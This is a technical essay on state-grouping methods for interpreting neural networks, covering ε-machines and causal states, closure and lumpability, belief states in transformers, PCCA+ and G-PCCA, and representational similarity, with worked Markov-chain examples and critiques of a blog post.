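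No coarser grouping predicts as well. The source is in the state "complete" two thirds of the time, so an observer who merged the two states would always give a 1 the probability 2/3. This would cost a quarter of a bit of predictive information per symbol. A finer grouping is possible but wasteful. Splitting "complete" according to whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1 doesn't improve any prediction, and it raises the memory the observer needs. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure this memory by the statistical complexity,

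$$C_\mu=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the long-run probability of state *i*. It is 0.92 bits for the two causal states and 1.58 bits for the three finer ones.

In general, the best grouping merges histories exactly when they give the same distribution over futures. These mergers lose no predictive information, whereas merging histories with different distributions replaces those distributions with their average, which always carries less information. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) lists theorems stating that the ε-machine, which uses this grouping, predicts optimally, that it is the smallest model that does, and that any other model that is both optimal and smallest is equivalent to it. "Smallest" here means storing the least information, and *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) states the result in those terms.

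The definition demands equal probabilities for the whole future, and the next step alone can be misleading. Consider a worker who works two days and then rests for two:

| Last two days | Tomorrow | Next two days |
|---|---|---|
| rest, work | work | work, rest |
| work, work | rest | rest, rest |
| work, rest | rest | rest, work |
| rest, rest | work | work, work |

Grouping histories by what happens tomorrow gives two classes, and grouping them by what happens over the next two days gives four. A longer horizon can split classes but never merge them, and the causal states are the limit as the horizon grows.

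Despite their name, causal states are defined by prediction and need not cause what they predict. Brodu (2009), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, points out that sneezing predicts illness without causing it. Aguilar (2026), in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, finds the causal states of a row of magnetic spins by treating the left half as the "past" and the right half as the "future", though the two are separated in space rather than time.

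### Predicting only what matters

Most interpreters want to predict only some of a network's behaviour. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, evaluate a coarse description by how well it predicts a chosen observable. For a flock of birds, this might be the flock's centre of mass rather than each bird's position. They also consider how much computation the description requires, which the definition of causal states leaves out.

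Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, build the choice of observable into the equivalence relation. They start with a fine-grained process *X* and a coarse variable *Z* = *f*(*X*). In a neural network, *X* could be all the activations and *Z* the output. Two histories of *X* are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future of *Z*:

$$\overleftarrow{x}\equiv_{\upsilon}\overleftarrow{x}'\iff P(\overrightarrow{z}\mid\overleftarrow{x})=P(\overrightarrow{z}\mid\overleftarrow{x}')\quad\text{for every future }\overrightarrow{z}.$$

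The resulting classes and their transitions form the υ-machine of *Z* (υ is the Greek letter upsilon). *Z* also has an ordinary ε-machine, which predicts the same future from the past of *Z* alone.

An observer who sees less of a process can need a more complicated model to predict what they see. For example, a process *X* has states *a*, *b* and *c*. From *a* or *b*, it moves to *a*, *b* or *c* with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. From *c*, it moves to *a* with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays in *c*. *Z* is A when *X* is in state *a* and B otherwise. An observer who sees *X* needs only two classes, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. An observer who sees only *Z* needs infinitely many, because the chance that the next value is A depends on how long the current run of Bs has lasted. The chance is 0.375 after one B, 0.3 after two and 0.268 after three, and it keeps falling towards 0.25 because a longer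 run makes *c* more likely. Rosas and colleagues use a process of this kind to show that merging states of the finer level's ε-machine doesn't always produce the coarser level's. This gives someone interpreting a network a reason to look inside it even when only the output matters.

*Fruit of Preterition* presents "υ-machine" as its author's own coinage, but Rosas and colleagues had used the name two years earlier. The post also applies the name to something different, a version of the ε-machine that uses kernels to handle continuous states.

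### Levels that need no detail from below

If the past of *Z* predicts the future of *Z* as well as the past of *X* does, nobody needs the fine detail to predict *Z*. Rosas and colleagues call this information closure. In their notation, the information that the fine past adds to the coarse past is zero:

$$I(\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{Z}\mid\overleftarrow{Z})=0.$$

Causal closure means that the ε-machine and the υ-machine of *Z* have the same states up to relabelling, so every distinction in *X* that matters for *Z* is visible in *Z*. Computational closure means that the causal states of *Z* are groups of causal states of *X*. Coarse-graining the data and then building the ε-machine therefore gives the same machine as building the ε-machine first and then coarse-graining it. This resembles Jenner's consistency test, with probabilities added.

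Closure is related to lumpability, an older property of Markov chains. A chain is strongly lumpable for a given grouping if the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities whatever the starting distribution. This is true exactly when any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. A chain is weakly lumpable if the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

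A simple model of a gas passes this check. It has 40 molecules in two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability *q*. If the first chamber holds *z* molecules, *z* falls by one with probability *qz*/40 and rises by one with probability *q*(40 − *z*)/40, regardless of which molecules are in it. A model with 41 states, one for each value of *z*, therefore predicts *z* as well as a model that tracks all of the roughly one trillion arrangements of individual molecules.

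Rosas and colleagues connect the three kinds of closure in three theorems, all for stationary processes with discrete values. In Theorem 1, they show that information closure and causal closure are equivalent. This is a little surprising, because information closure is defined by comparing only amounts of information, while causal closure is defined by comparing whole machines. The equivalence holds because if the past of *Z* already predicts optimally, it must contain every distinction that the υ-machine makes.

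By Theorem 2, a causally closed level is also computationally closed, provided that *Z* depends only on the present state of *X*. Without this condition, the conclusion can fail. For example, if *Z* repeats *X* with a one-step delay, *Z* is causally closed whenever *X* is a Markov chain, but the present causal state of *X* does not in general determine the previous one.

Theorem 3 relates closure to lumpability. If *Z* is computationally closed, the causal states of *X* are weakly lumpable, and any weakly lumpable grouping of them gives a computationally closed level. Information closure and strong lumpability correspond in the same way if the chain of causal states can also get from any state to any other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. Going from closure to lumpability also requires that *Z* depend only on the present state of *X*. Analysts can therefore look for closed levels by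 applying existing algorithms for lumpable groupings to the causal states rather than the raw states.

Computational closure alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose a fair coin chooses each letter of a sequence, A or B, one step ahead. The state of *X* consists of the present letter and the next one, and *Z* shows only the present letter. The letters in *Z* look like independent coin tosses, so the ε-machine of *Z* has a single state. That state trivially groups all the causal states of *X* together, so *Z* is computationally closed. But an observer of *X* always knows the next letter, which is the only one that can be predicted, and *Z* gives no information about it, so *Z* is not informationally closed.

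A level can be informationally closed without computing anything. Suppose *X* consists of some interesting process together with a stream of independent dice rolls, and *Z* records only the rolls. The past doesn't help predict the next roll, so the fine past adds nothing to the coarse past, and *Z* is informationally closed. Its ε-machine has one state and stores nothing, like the ε-machine of a variable that never changes. An analyst who relies on information closure can also count the same computation twice. If *X* contains two copies of one process, each copy is a closed level. Rosas and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the ε-machines of closed levels and treating levels with the same machine as one.

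They also apply the theory to a neural network, although not one that training has shaped. A Hopfield network is a model of memory in which every neuron is either on (1) or off (−1), and the weights store a set of patterns *p*¹, *p*², and so on. The coarse variables are the overlaps between the present state and the patterns. For a network of *n* neurons, they are

$$Z^\mu=\frac1n\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i.$$

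An overlap is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The formula for the weights is $w_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$, so the total input to neuron *j* is

$$h_j=\sum_i w_{ij}X_i=\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu.$$

This input determines the probability that the neuron is on at the next step. The overlaps therefore contain everything about the current state that affects the next state, including the next overlaps, so they form a closed level.

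With four neurons and the single stored pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the states (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) differ in every neuron. Both have an overlap of 0 with the stored pattern, so in both cases each neuron is equally likely to be on or off at the next step. The two states therefore give the same probabilities for all future states. This is a strong example in favor of grouping by predictive equivalence, but it relies on a formula for the weights that shows which coarse variables to use, and we can't read those variables off the weights of a trained transformer in the same way.

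### Estimating and comparing futures

So far, we have assumed that all the probabilities are known. In practice, a passage of a few hundred words will probably never occur twice, so we can't estimate the probabilities of what follows it by counting. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* says the main drawback of the approach is that there is no general-purpose method for constructing the ε-machine. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to large systems is estimating large ε-machines.

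To handle histories that do not recur, Brodu's algorithm borrows information from similar ones. It estimates the distribution of the target given each observed history, weighting nearby observations more heavily, and then groups histories whose estimated distributions are close. The target can be something other than a future value, and in one application it is the value of a pixel, with the surrounding patch of image as the "history".

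Brodu and Crutchfield took a different route in *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), and *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) continues this work. As *Fruit of Preterition* explains the idea, a function φ turns every possible future into a list of features, and the average of these lists represents the whole distribution:

$$\mu(\overleftarrow{x})=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\overrightarrow{x})\mid\overleftarrow{x}\big].$$

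Histories with equal averages go into the same causal state, so the grouping depends on which features are averaged. Suppose the number 5 always follows one history, while 0 and 10 are equally likely after another. If φ(*x*) = *x*, both averages are 5, and the two histories share a state. If φ(*x*) = (*x*, *x*²), the averages are (5, 25) and (5, 50), and the histories go into different states. Some kernels use infinitely many features, chosen so that equal averages guarantee equal distributions.

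The post proposes to use gradients as the features, so that both ways of grouping would start from the eNTK. That would be economical, but it would also merge any futures that differ only in ways the average gradient does not register. The analyst also still has to choose a tolerance for treating estimated averages as equal. (The post also wants to run PCCA+ on the map from past to future, which takes a version for non-reversible chains.)

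A clear purpose can justify groups larger than the causal states. In Brodu's example, someone must decide whether to put equipment outdoors. The payoff is 1 if it is outside in the sun, −2 if it is outside in the rain, −1 if it is inside in the sun and 0 if it is inside in the rain. If the chance of sun is *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* − 2 for putting the equipment out and −*p* for keeping it in, so putting it out is better whenever *p* is above one half. A history that gives a 60% chance of sun and one that gives a 90% chance belong to different causal states but have the same best action. Brodu defines one grouping by the best action alone, and a finer one, called the decisional states, by both the best action and its expected payoff. The expected payoffs for these two histories are −0.2 and 0.7, so they belong to different decisional states.

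No payoff of this kind requires a finer grouping than the causal states, because histories with the same predicted future have the same expected payoff for every action. An analyst who has the causal states can later merge them to get the groups for any such payoff, without going back to the data. This is perhaps the best practical argument for causal states, although the merged process may no longer be a Markov chain.

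### Which future?

For a neural network, "the future" can mean the later tokens in the data, the network's next output or its later activations. Suppose a transformer reads the worker's rota from the table above and predicts the next day.

If we define the future as the rest of the data, there are four classes, one for each row of the table. The rota determines these classes, so they would be the same even if the network had never been trained. An interpreter can use them to learn which distinctions a perfect predictor of the rota must draw, but not which ones this network draws.

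If we define the future as only the next output, the classes depend on the network. A well-trained network predicts "work" both after two days of rest and after the first day back, so these histories fall in the same class, and there are two classes in total. A network that has learned only that work and rest are equally common gives the same output after every history, so there is only one class. Defining the future this way suits an interpreter who wants to describe behaviour one step at a time, but it groups histories that lead to different outputs a day later.

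If the future means the network's own later activations, the classes can be much finer. The activations might record how many days the rota has covered so far, which makes no difference to the schedule. Two histories of different length would then be in different classes even if the network's outputs after them always agreed. On a fixed input, the calculation from one layer to the next is deterministic, so there are no probabilities to compare. Two activation vectors are equivalent only if the later layers map them to exactly the same values, as the function max(0, *x*) does with −1 and −5. The analyst can still compare probabilities by averaging over the tokens that might come next.

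The phrase "the causal states of the model" is therefore incomplete unless the interpreter specifies which future is meant. In most work on transformers, researchers use the first meaning. They derive the classes from a known data source and then look for them in the network.

### Why exact classes run out

In the source with paired 1s, an observer can tell the state after seeing a single 0, but in some other sources the observer can never be sure of it. In a hidden Markov model, the observer sees the symbols a Markov chain prints but not its states. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, L and R, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in L and 0.2 in R. The observer can never be sure which state the machine is in and can only estimate the probability that it is in L. This probability is the observer's belief state. With more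 hidden states, the belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each state.

Bayes' rule updates the belief after each symbol. Starting from 0.5, a 1 raises it to 0.8. A second 1 raises it to 0.92, while a 0 would have lowered it to 0.42. Further 1s raise it to 0.953 and then 0.962, approaching but never reaching a limit of about 0.964. The higher the belief, the more likely the next symbol is a 1, so histories with different beliefs belong to different causal states. Runs of 1s alone produce infinitely many causal states. With three hidden states, the beliefs are points in a triangle, and for some processes they form a fractal with uncountably many points. Shalizi and Crutchfield leave open whether the set of causal states is finite, countable or a continuum.

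(PCCA+ also placed items in a simplex, but there a position gave degrees of membership in groups. Here it gives the probabilities of hidden states, each of which the machine is either in or not in.)

Exact grouping then achieves very little, because almost every history ends up in its own class. The belief state still simplifies histories greatly. For a source with three hidden states, it replaces a history of any length with two probabilities, since the third follows from the other two. But these probabilities are coordinates rather than group labels, so an interpreter who wants a finite list of groups has to accept some error. A later section discusses this problem.

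### Belief states in transformers

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and looked for belief states in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Because they knew the source, they could calculate the correct belief at every token and compare it with the activations. They found that the residual stream encoded the belief linearly, so a weighted sum of the activations gave the probability of each hidden state (recounted in Jerpelea, 2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*). The network had learned to track a hidden variable that it never saw, although training had only rewarded it for predicting the next token.

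Ordinary text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once, such as topic, tone and grammar. A single belief over all their combinations would be enormous. Even five independent variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a single belief would need 242 numbers, whereas five separate beliefs would need only ten in total. Shai and colleagues tested this case in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), using several hidden Markov models at once. According to Jerpelea's summary, the transformer learned a separate belief for each hidden variable and stored the beliefs in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. This result is encouraging for analyzing a network in parts, but the data were again synthetic.

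Jerpelea tried to get closer to real text. Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the model's activations slightly in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction was the hidden variable. It stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it changed about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents and compared it with an ideal observer, which was given the ring and Gemma's exact token probabilities and could therefore compute the correct belief about which direction was active.

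A linear readout of the new transformer's activations accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's belief. It identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions with equal probability, the figures were 41% and 52% on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from identifying the directions by their effect on the text, which both networks had learned to do. Only the eight-point difference in variation explained can come from having learned the ring. Consistent with this, the two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

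The arrangement of the eight states gives clearer evidence that the network had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens from before the first change so that previous states could not distort the averages. In the network trained on the ring, a circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variation between these averages and fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders. In the two comparison networks, the correct order did not stand out from the others. However, the circle was not the most prominent pattern in the activations, and Jerpelea tested only one kind of hidden variable. The result is also correlational, because Jerpelea did not intervene on the network.

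In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) chose a source with a finite number of causal states. Each of its "sentences" has three symbols in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects, each with the value plus or minus. The sentences come from three contexts, each with its own alphabet and probability that an effect matches the cause. If that probability is 0.8, one "plus" effect makes it 80% likely that the cause is also plus, and two make it 94% likely. If the two effects disagree, in either order, the evidence cancels out and the belief returns to 50%, as at the start of the sentence. But this is a different causal state from the start, because only one symbol remains instead of three.

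Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. For one context, they withheld all training in predicting the cause from its two effects. The networks still made reasonable predictions, with an error about ten times their overall average but far below that of a random baseline. The causal states give no reason to expect this, because the contexts share no symbols. Histories from different contexts therefore always have different futures, and predictive equivalence never groups them together. They suggested that the networks would instead rely on similarities between states that are not equivalent, and found that the networks represented the cause and effect symbols in a similar arrangement in every context.

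## When the two groupings agree and when they part

A four-state Markov chain shows that the same states can have one clean grouping by metastability and a different, equally clean one by predictive equivalence. Each state pairs a side (left or right) with a symbol (*a* or *b*). At each step, the side switches with probability 0.05. The symbol moves independently of the side. After an *a*, the next symbol is *a* with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.8, and after a *b* these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The chain outputs only the symbol.

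### One chain, two groupings

The probability of a move is the side's probability times the symbol's, so the chain goes from (left, *a*) to (left, *b*) with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With the states in the order (left, *a*), (left, *b*), (right, *a*), (right, *b*), the full matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.19&0.76&0.01&0.04\\0.665&0.285&0.035&0.015\\0.01&0.04&0.19&0.76\\0.035&0.015&0.665&0.285\end{pmatrix}$$

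On its own, the side has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, and the symbol has 1 and −0.5. Because the two move independently, the eigenvalues of the whole chain are the products of these numbers:

| Eigenvalue | left, *a* | left, *b* | right, *a* | right, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.45 | 8 | −7 | −8 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 8 | −7 | 8 | −7 |

The eigenvalues drop sharply after 0.9, which suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.9 has one value on the left and another on the right, so PCCA+ returns the two sides, with memberships of exactly 0 and 1. This is a nearly ideal metastable grouping, since a walker leaves its side on only 5% of steps. But the side carries no information about the outputs at any future step, because the symbol moves the same way on both sides.

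Predictive equivalence instead groups the states by symbol. The states (left, *a*) and (right, *a*) give the same probabilities for every future sequence of symbols, so they belong together, and so do (left, *b*) and (right, *b*). An observer who knows nothing about the present state has 0.997 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Knowing the current symbol reduces this by about 0.19 bits, to 0.807 bits on average, and lets the observer guess the next symbol correctly 75% of the time. An observer who knows only the side can do no better than always guess *b*, which is right 53% of the time.

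Both groupings are lumpable, so lumpability can't be used to choose between them. From either state on the left, the chain crosses to the right with a total probability of 0.05, and from either *a*-state it moves to a *b*-state with a total probability of 0.8. *A robust spectral method for finding lumpings and meta stable states* (2008) treats metastable states as a special case of approximate lumping, and here the grouping by symbol is a lumping but isn't metastable. That grouping has its own eigenvector, with eigenvalue −0.5, whose values are the same on both sides. PCCA+ would return the symbols if given that eigenvector, but the rule of keeping the eigenvalues above the gap selects the eigenvector that separates left from right.

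Predicting a different output changes the predictive groups, even though the chain stays the same. If the output were the side, (left, *a*) and (left, *b*) would be predictively equivalent, and the two groupings would coincide. If the output were the whole state, no states would merge, since no two rows of the matrix are equal. The metastable grouping doesn't depend on the output, so it is the same in all three cases.

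### Does reversibility mark the boundary?

A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from *i* to *j* as often as from *j* to *i*:

$$\pi_iP_{ij}=\pi_jP_{ji},$$

where π*ᵢ* is the share of time that the chain spends in state *i*. A recording of such a chain looks statistically the same when played backwards. Any random walk built from a symmetric table of similarities has this property, also known as detailed balance. The post on Fruit of Preterition contrasts this with prediction, which runs from past to future and generally lacks the symmetry. It concludes that the limit of reversible methods lies "exactly at the boundary between similarity and computation".

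The four-state chain is a counterexample. It spends 7/30 of its time in (left, *a*) and 8/30 in (left, *b*). The flow from the first to the second is 7/30 × 0.76 and the flow back is 8/30 × 0.665, and both equal 0.177. The other pairs balance too. So the chain is reversible, and the two groupings still differ. The flows even form a symmetric table, and if an analyst treated them as similarities, the diffusion-map construction with α = 0 would produce exactly this chain. (They could not be cosines, because some states have a larger entry with another state than with themselves.)

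The metastable sets can also be the causal states when the chain is not reversible. We get an example by adding a third side, the middle, and letting the chain change sides only from left to middle, from middle to right and from right to left, each time with probability 0.05. The output in this example is the side.

Finding predictive groups doesn't require an irreversible walk either. Suppose an analyst compares the four original states by their probabilities for the next symbol, which are (0.2, 0.8) or (0.7, 0.3), and defines the similarity of two states as exp(−*d*²/0.1), where *d* is the distance between their pairs of probabilities. States with the same symbol then have a similarity of 1, and the others have about 0.007. The similarities are symmetric, so the walk built from them is reversible. Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.987, 0 and 0, and ordinary PCCA+ groups the states by symbol. The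 method is the same as before, but the analyst has compared predicted futures instead of flows between states. The number 0.1 sets the tolerance, which the analyst still has to choose.

The post is right in a narrower, practical sense, because ordinary PCCA+ only handles reversible chains. Symmetric similarities always give a reversible walk, but a process in time may not be reversible. For example, ordinary PCCA+ can't handle the worker's rota from the previous section, whose four causal states follow each other in a fixed cycle, with eigenvalues 1, −1 and the imaginary numbers *i* and −*i*.

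### What G-PCCA adds

PCCA+ requires eigenvectors that are real and that are orthogonal when each state is weighted by its long-run probability. Reversibility guarantees both properties. Reuter, Weber and colleagues (2018) observed that the standard tools for building Markov models of molecules enforce detailed balance, which distorts a process that lacks it. They helped develop a generalisation, called G-PCCA or GenPCCA, for chains that aren't reversible.

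Fackeldey, Sikorski and Weber (2018), in *Spectral Clustering for Non-reversible Markov Chains*, explain how it works. It replaces the eigenvectors with Schur vectors, which are real and orthogonal for any chain. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix *X*, then

$$PX=X\Lambda.$$

For eigenvectors, Λ would have the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here it may also have entries above the diagonal, and each pair of complex eigenvalues takes up a two-by-two block. The chain maps any combination of the chosen vectors to another such combination, which is enough for the rest of the method to go through. PCCA+ then finds the memberships from *X* as usual. The resulting coarse matrix *G*(*P*) satisfies

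$$G(P)^k=G(P^k),$$

so coarse-graining first and then taking *k* steps gives the same matrix as taking *k* steps first. This is a version of the consistency test that Jenner proposed for abstractions.

Fackeldey and colleagues compare G-PCCA with the usual workaround, which is to make the chain reversible and then apply PCCA+. Their first network has nine states in three metastable sets, with one-way links between the sets, and the two eigenvalues after 1 are 0.9483 ± 0.0279*i*. The workaround gave one state equal memberships in two groups, whereas G-PCCA gave it unequal memberships, in line with the direction of the links.

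They also used recordings of people's eye movements over paintings, treating each fixation point as a state. For Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, one setting put the two saints in a single group, although the Madonna stands between them, because viewers looked back and forth between the saints. Clustering by position alone would not have joined them. Here, too, the experimenter chose the number of groups to match the number of objects they saw in the picture, rather than deriving it from the spectrum.

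The method can also find groups that aren't metastable. Djurdjevac Conrad, Weber and Schütte, in *Finding Dominant Structures of Nonreversible Markov Processes*, point out that the main structures of irreversible processes are often cycles. To find cycles, an analyst sorts the Schur values by how close they are to the unit circle (the complex numbers of size 1) instead of to 1 itself. In an example by Fackeldey and colleagues, 30 states form three blocks of ten, and the chain mostly moves from the first block to the second, then to the third and back to the first. The states in a block have only their likely next block in common, and the chain stays in its current block on just 4% to 8% of steps, but G-PCCA still finds the three blocks.

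That is much closer to predictive equivalence than to metastability, so the post has good reason to recommend G-PCCA for its second axis. But the futures in this example are moves of the whole chain, not of a chosen output. On the four-state chain, G-PCCA would group the states by side again. *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes* (2020) notes that the Schur decomposition of a reversible process equals its spectral decomposition, so on this reversible chain G-PCCA would start from the same vectors as PCCA+. Sorting the eigenvalues by distance from the unit circle wouldn't change this, because 0.9 is closer to the circle than −0.5 is.

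### Slow modes and predictive modes

The post counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to the slow modes, the patterns with eigenvalues above the gap. In the four-state chain this rule keeps a feature that is useless for predicting the output. There are conditions under which it works, however. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, derived them by treating the choice of variables as a problem of compression. They encode the present state *X*ₜ in a summary *H*ₜ, which may be partly random, and look for the summary that minimises

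$$I(H_t;X_t)-\beta\,I(H_t;X_{t+\Delta t}).$$

The first term is the information the summary stores about the present, and the second is the information it provides about the future. The number β weights the second term against the first. When β is small, the weighted gain in predictive information is always less than the information stored, so the best summary ignores the state. Once β passes a threshold, the best summary depends on the state. Schmitt and colleagues prove that just above this threshold the summary depends on the slowest mode, with a correction from the next mode that shrinks as the gap between the two modes grows. For reversible systems there is no correction.

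The theorem assumes that the process is Markovian and has settled into its long-run distribution. More importantly here, it assumes that the target is the entire future state. In the four-state chain, the side carries 0.71 bits about the next state and the symbol only 0.19. Five steps ahead, the side still carries 0.27 bits and the symbol less than 0.001. A summary with room for only one of them should therefore keep the side, which is also the choice under the slow-mode rule. If the target is the output instead, the side carries no information about it at any distance, and the symbol is the first feature to store. Slow and predictive features thus coincide when the analyst wants to predict the whole state from a very small summary, and the case for slow modes is stronger for predictions further ahead.

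Noise affects how many groups are worth having. Schmitt and colleagues simulated a particle in a landscape with two large wells, each divided into two smaller ones. With little noise, a summary with two labels gave roughly one bit of information about the future, and four labels gave roughly two. With more noise, the particle crossed the shallow barriers so easily that two labels captured almost all of the information about the future. Likewise, four eigenvalues were close to 1 with little noise, but only two came before the gap with more noise.

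Keeping slow modes can also go wrong when the whole state is the target. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *Score the Algebra, Not the Span*, call this problem linear masking. Suppose the chain has six independent sides instead of one, each switching with probability 0.05, along with the same symbol as before. The whole chain's eigenvalues are again products. The six sides produce 2⁶ = 64 of them, and even the smallest, 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, is larger in size than the symbol's −0.5. An analyst who kept the 64 slowest of the 128 modes would have no information about the symbol, even though seven two-valued variables describe the state completely. Most of the 64 modes are redundant because they are products of the six modes that each describe a single side.

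Kozdoba and Mannor tested this on a ten-dimensional system with eight parts, two slow and six fast, which they assembled from published benchmarks. Neural networks trained to find the leading modes recovered nothing of the six fast parts until they had about 100 modes, although each part was predictable on its own. Their alternative method credits a set of coordinates with everything that can be computed from them, so products of coordinates don't need to be included separately. It recovered all eight parts with ten coordinates.

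This solves the problem of redundant modes but not that of relevance, because their score still measures how well the coordinates predict their own future, regardless of what the prediction is for. If the analyst allows only one two-valued coordinate for the original four-state chain, the side scores 0.81 and the symbol scores 0.25. An interpreter who wants to explain a network's output has to include that output in the criterion, as Rosas and colleagues do when they define causal states by the future of a chosen variable.

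### The same function with different representations

So far the states have come with their transition probabilities. In a neural network, the interpreter sees activations and has to judge whether alike representations mean alike computation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this exactly for one kind of network, in which two layers of weights act on the input without any nonlinear step between them:

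$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h.$$

The vector *h* is the hidden representation. A representational similarity matrix describes its geometry by recording the inner product between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. The network's function depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁.

Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the network has to return its input unchanged. Three possible networks are

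$$\begin{aligned}\text{A:}\quad&W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\\[4pt]\text{B:}\quad&W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\\[4pt]\text{C:}\quad&W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\end{aligned}$$

Neither a network's function nor its hidden representation determines the other. Networks A and B both return the input, but the hidden vectors for the two inputs are at right angles in A and at 45 degrees in B. Network C has the same hidden vectors as A but computes a different function, because it swaps the two numbers.

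The same freedom affects gradient similarity. If we sum the eNTK over both outputs, the cosine between the gradients for the two inputs is 0 in A and 0.34 in B. An analyst who groups inputs by gradient similarity could therefore get different groups from two networks that give identical outputs on every input. Grouping by predictive equivalence, when it is defined by the networks' outputs, always gives the same groups for both.

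How much freedom there is depends on which solution training finds. Braun and colleagues describe four nested or overlapping families of weights, all of which fit the training data as well as possible:

| Family | Extra condition | Hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | none | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | smallest *W*₂*W*₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | smallest hidden activity and *W*₂ together | fixed by the data |
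| Minimum weight-norm solutions | smallest *W*₁ and *W*₂ together | fixed by the data |

"Smallest" means having the smallest sum of squared entries. In the first two families, which Braun and colleagues call task-agnostic, the hidden vectors can be arranged almost freely. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant. In the two task-specific families, the hidden vectors can still rotate or flip as a whole, but the similarities between them are uniquely determined. With the smallest hidden activity and readout weights, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar representations.

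Why would trained networks end up in a task-specific family? They don't have to be in one to perform well on new data or to be robust to noise in the inputs. The effect of input noise depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, however it is divided between the two layers. A and B, for example, amplify input noise equally.

Noise in the weights behaves differently. The readout *W*₂ amplifies errors in *W*₁, while the hidden activity amplifies errors in *W*₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

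$$\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2,$$

where *X* contains the training inputs. This sum is 2 + 2 = 4 for A and 3 + 3 = 6 for B. The solutions that minimise it are exactly the ones with minimum representation norm, so a network that has to tolerate noise in its weights as well as possible must use a task-specific representation. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure of this kind, or training methods that favour small weights, could explain why separately trained networks often end up with similar representations. They present it as a bias of training, with no guarantee that a given network has it.

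The theorems cover only linear networks, but experiments with a nonlinear network gave results consistent with them. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label stayed the same for every training image. They also made changes that preserve the network's function exactly, such as adding neurons that send no signal onwards. The expanded networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, although duplicating neurons averaged out some of the noise.

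Representational similarity doesn't prove shared function, since even networks with identical hidden layers can compute different things. But researchers had to construct the most extreme counterexamples deliberately. In a network trained from small initial weights, similarities between hidden vectors probably reflect the task to some degree, though in practice it is hard to know how far a particular network is from that ideal.

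### Similarity as usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) seems to contradict half of this. It proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but not the reverse. Two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ of the same input *X* are defined as functionally similar for a task *Y* if neither provides information about *Y* beyond what the other provides, meaning that $I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)$ and $I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ are both zero.

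They are representationally similar if the same holds with the input *X* in place of *Y*. In ordinary networks, the input determines the activations, so this means that one could compute each representation from the other. Representational similarity implies functional similarity because, if neither representation adds information about the input beyond what the other provides, neither can add information about a quantity that depends only on the input. The converse fails because a task may need only part of the input. If the task is to report a picture's shape, a representation of shape and colour is functionally similar to one of shape alone, but they are not representationally similar.

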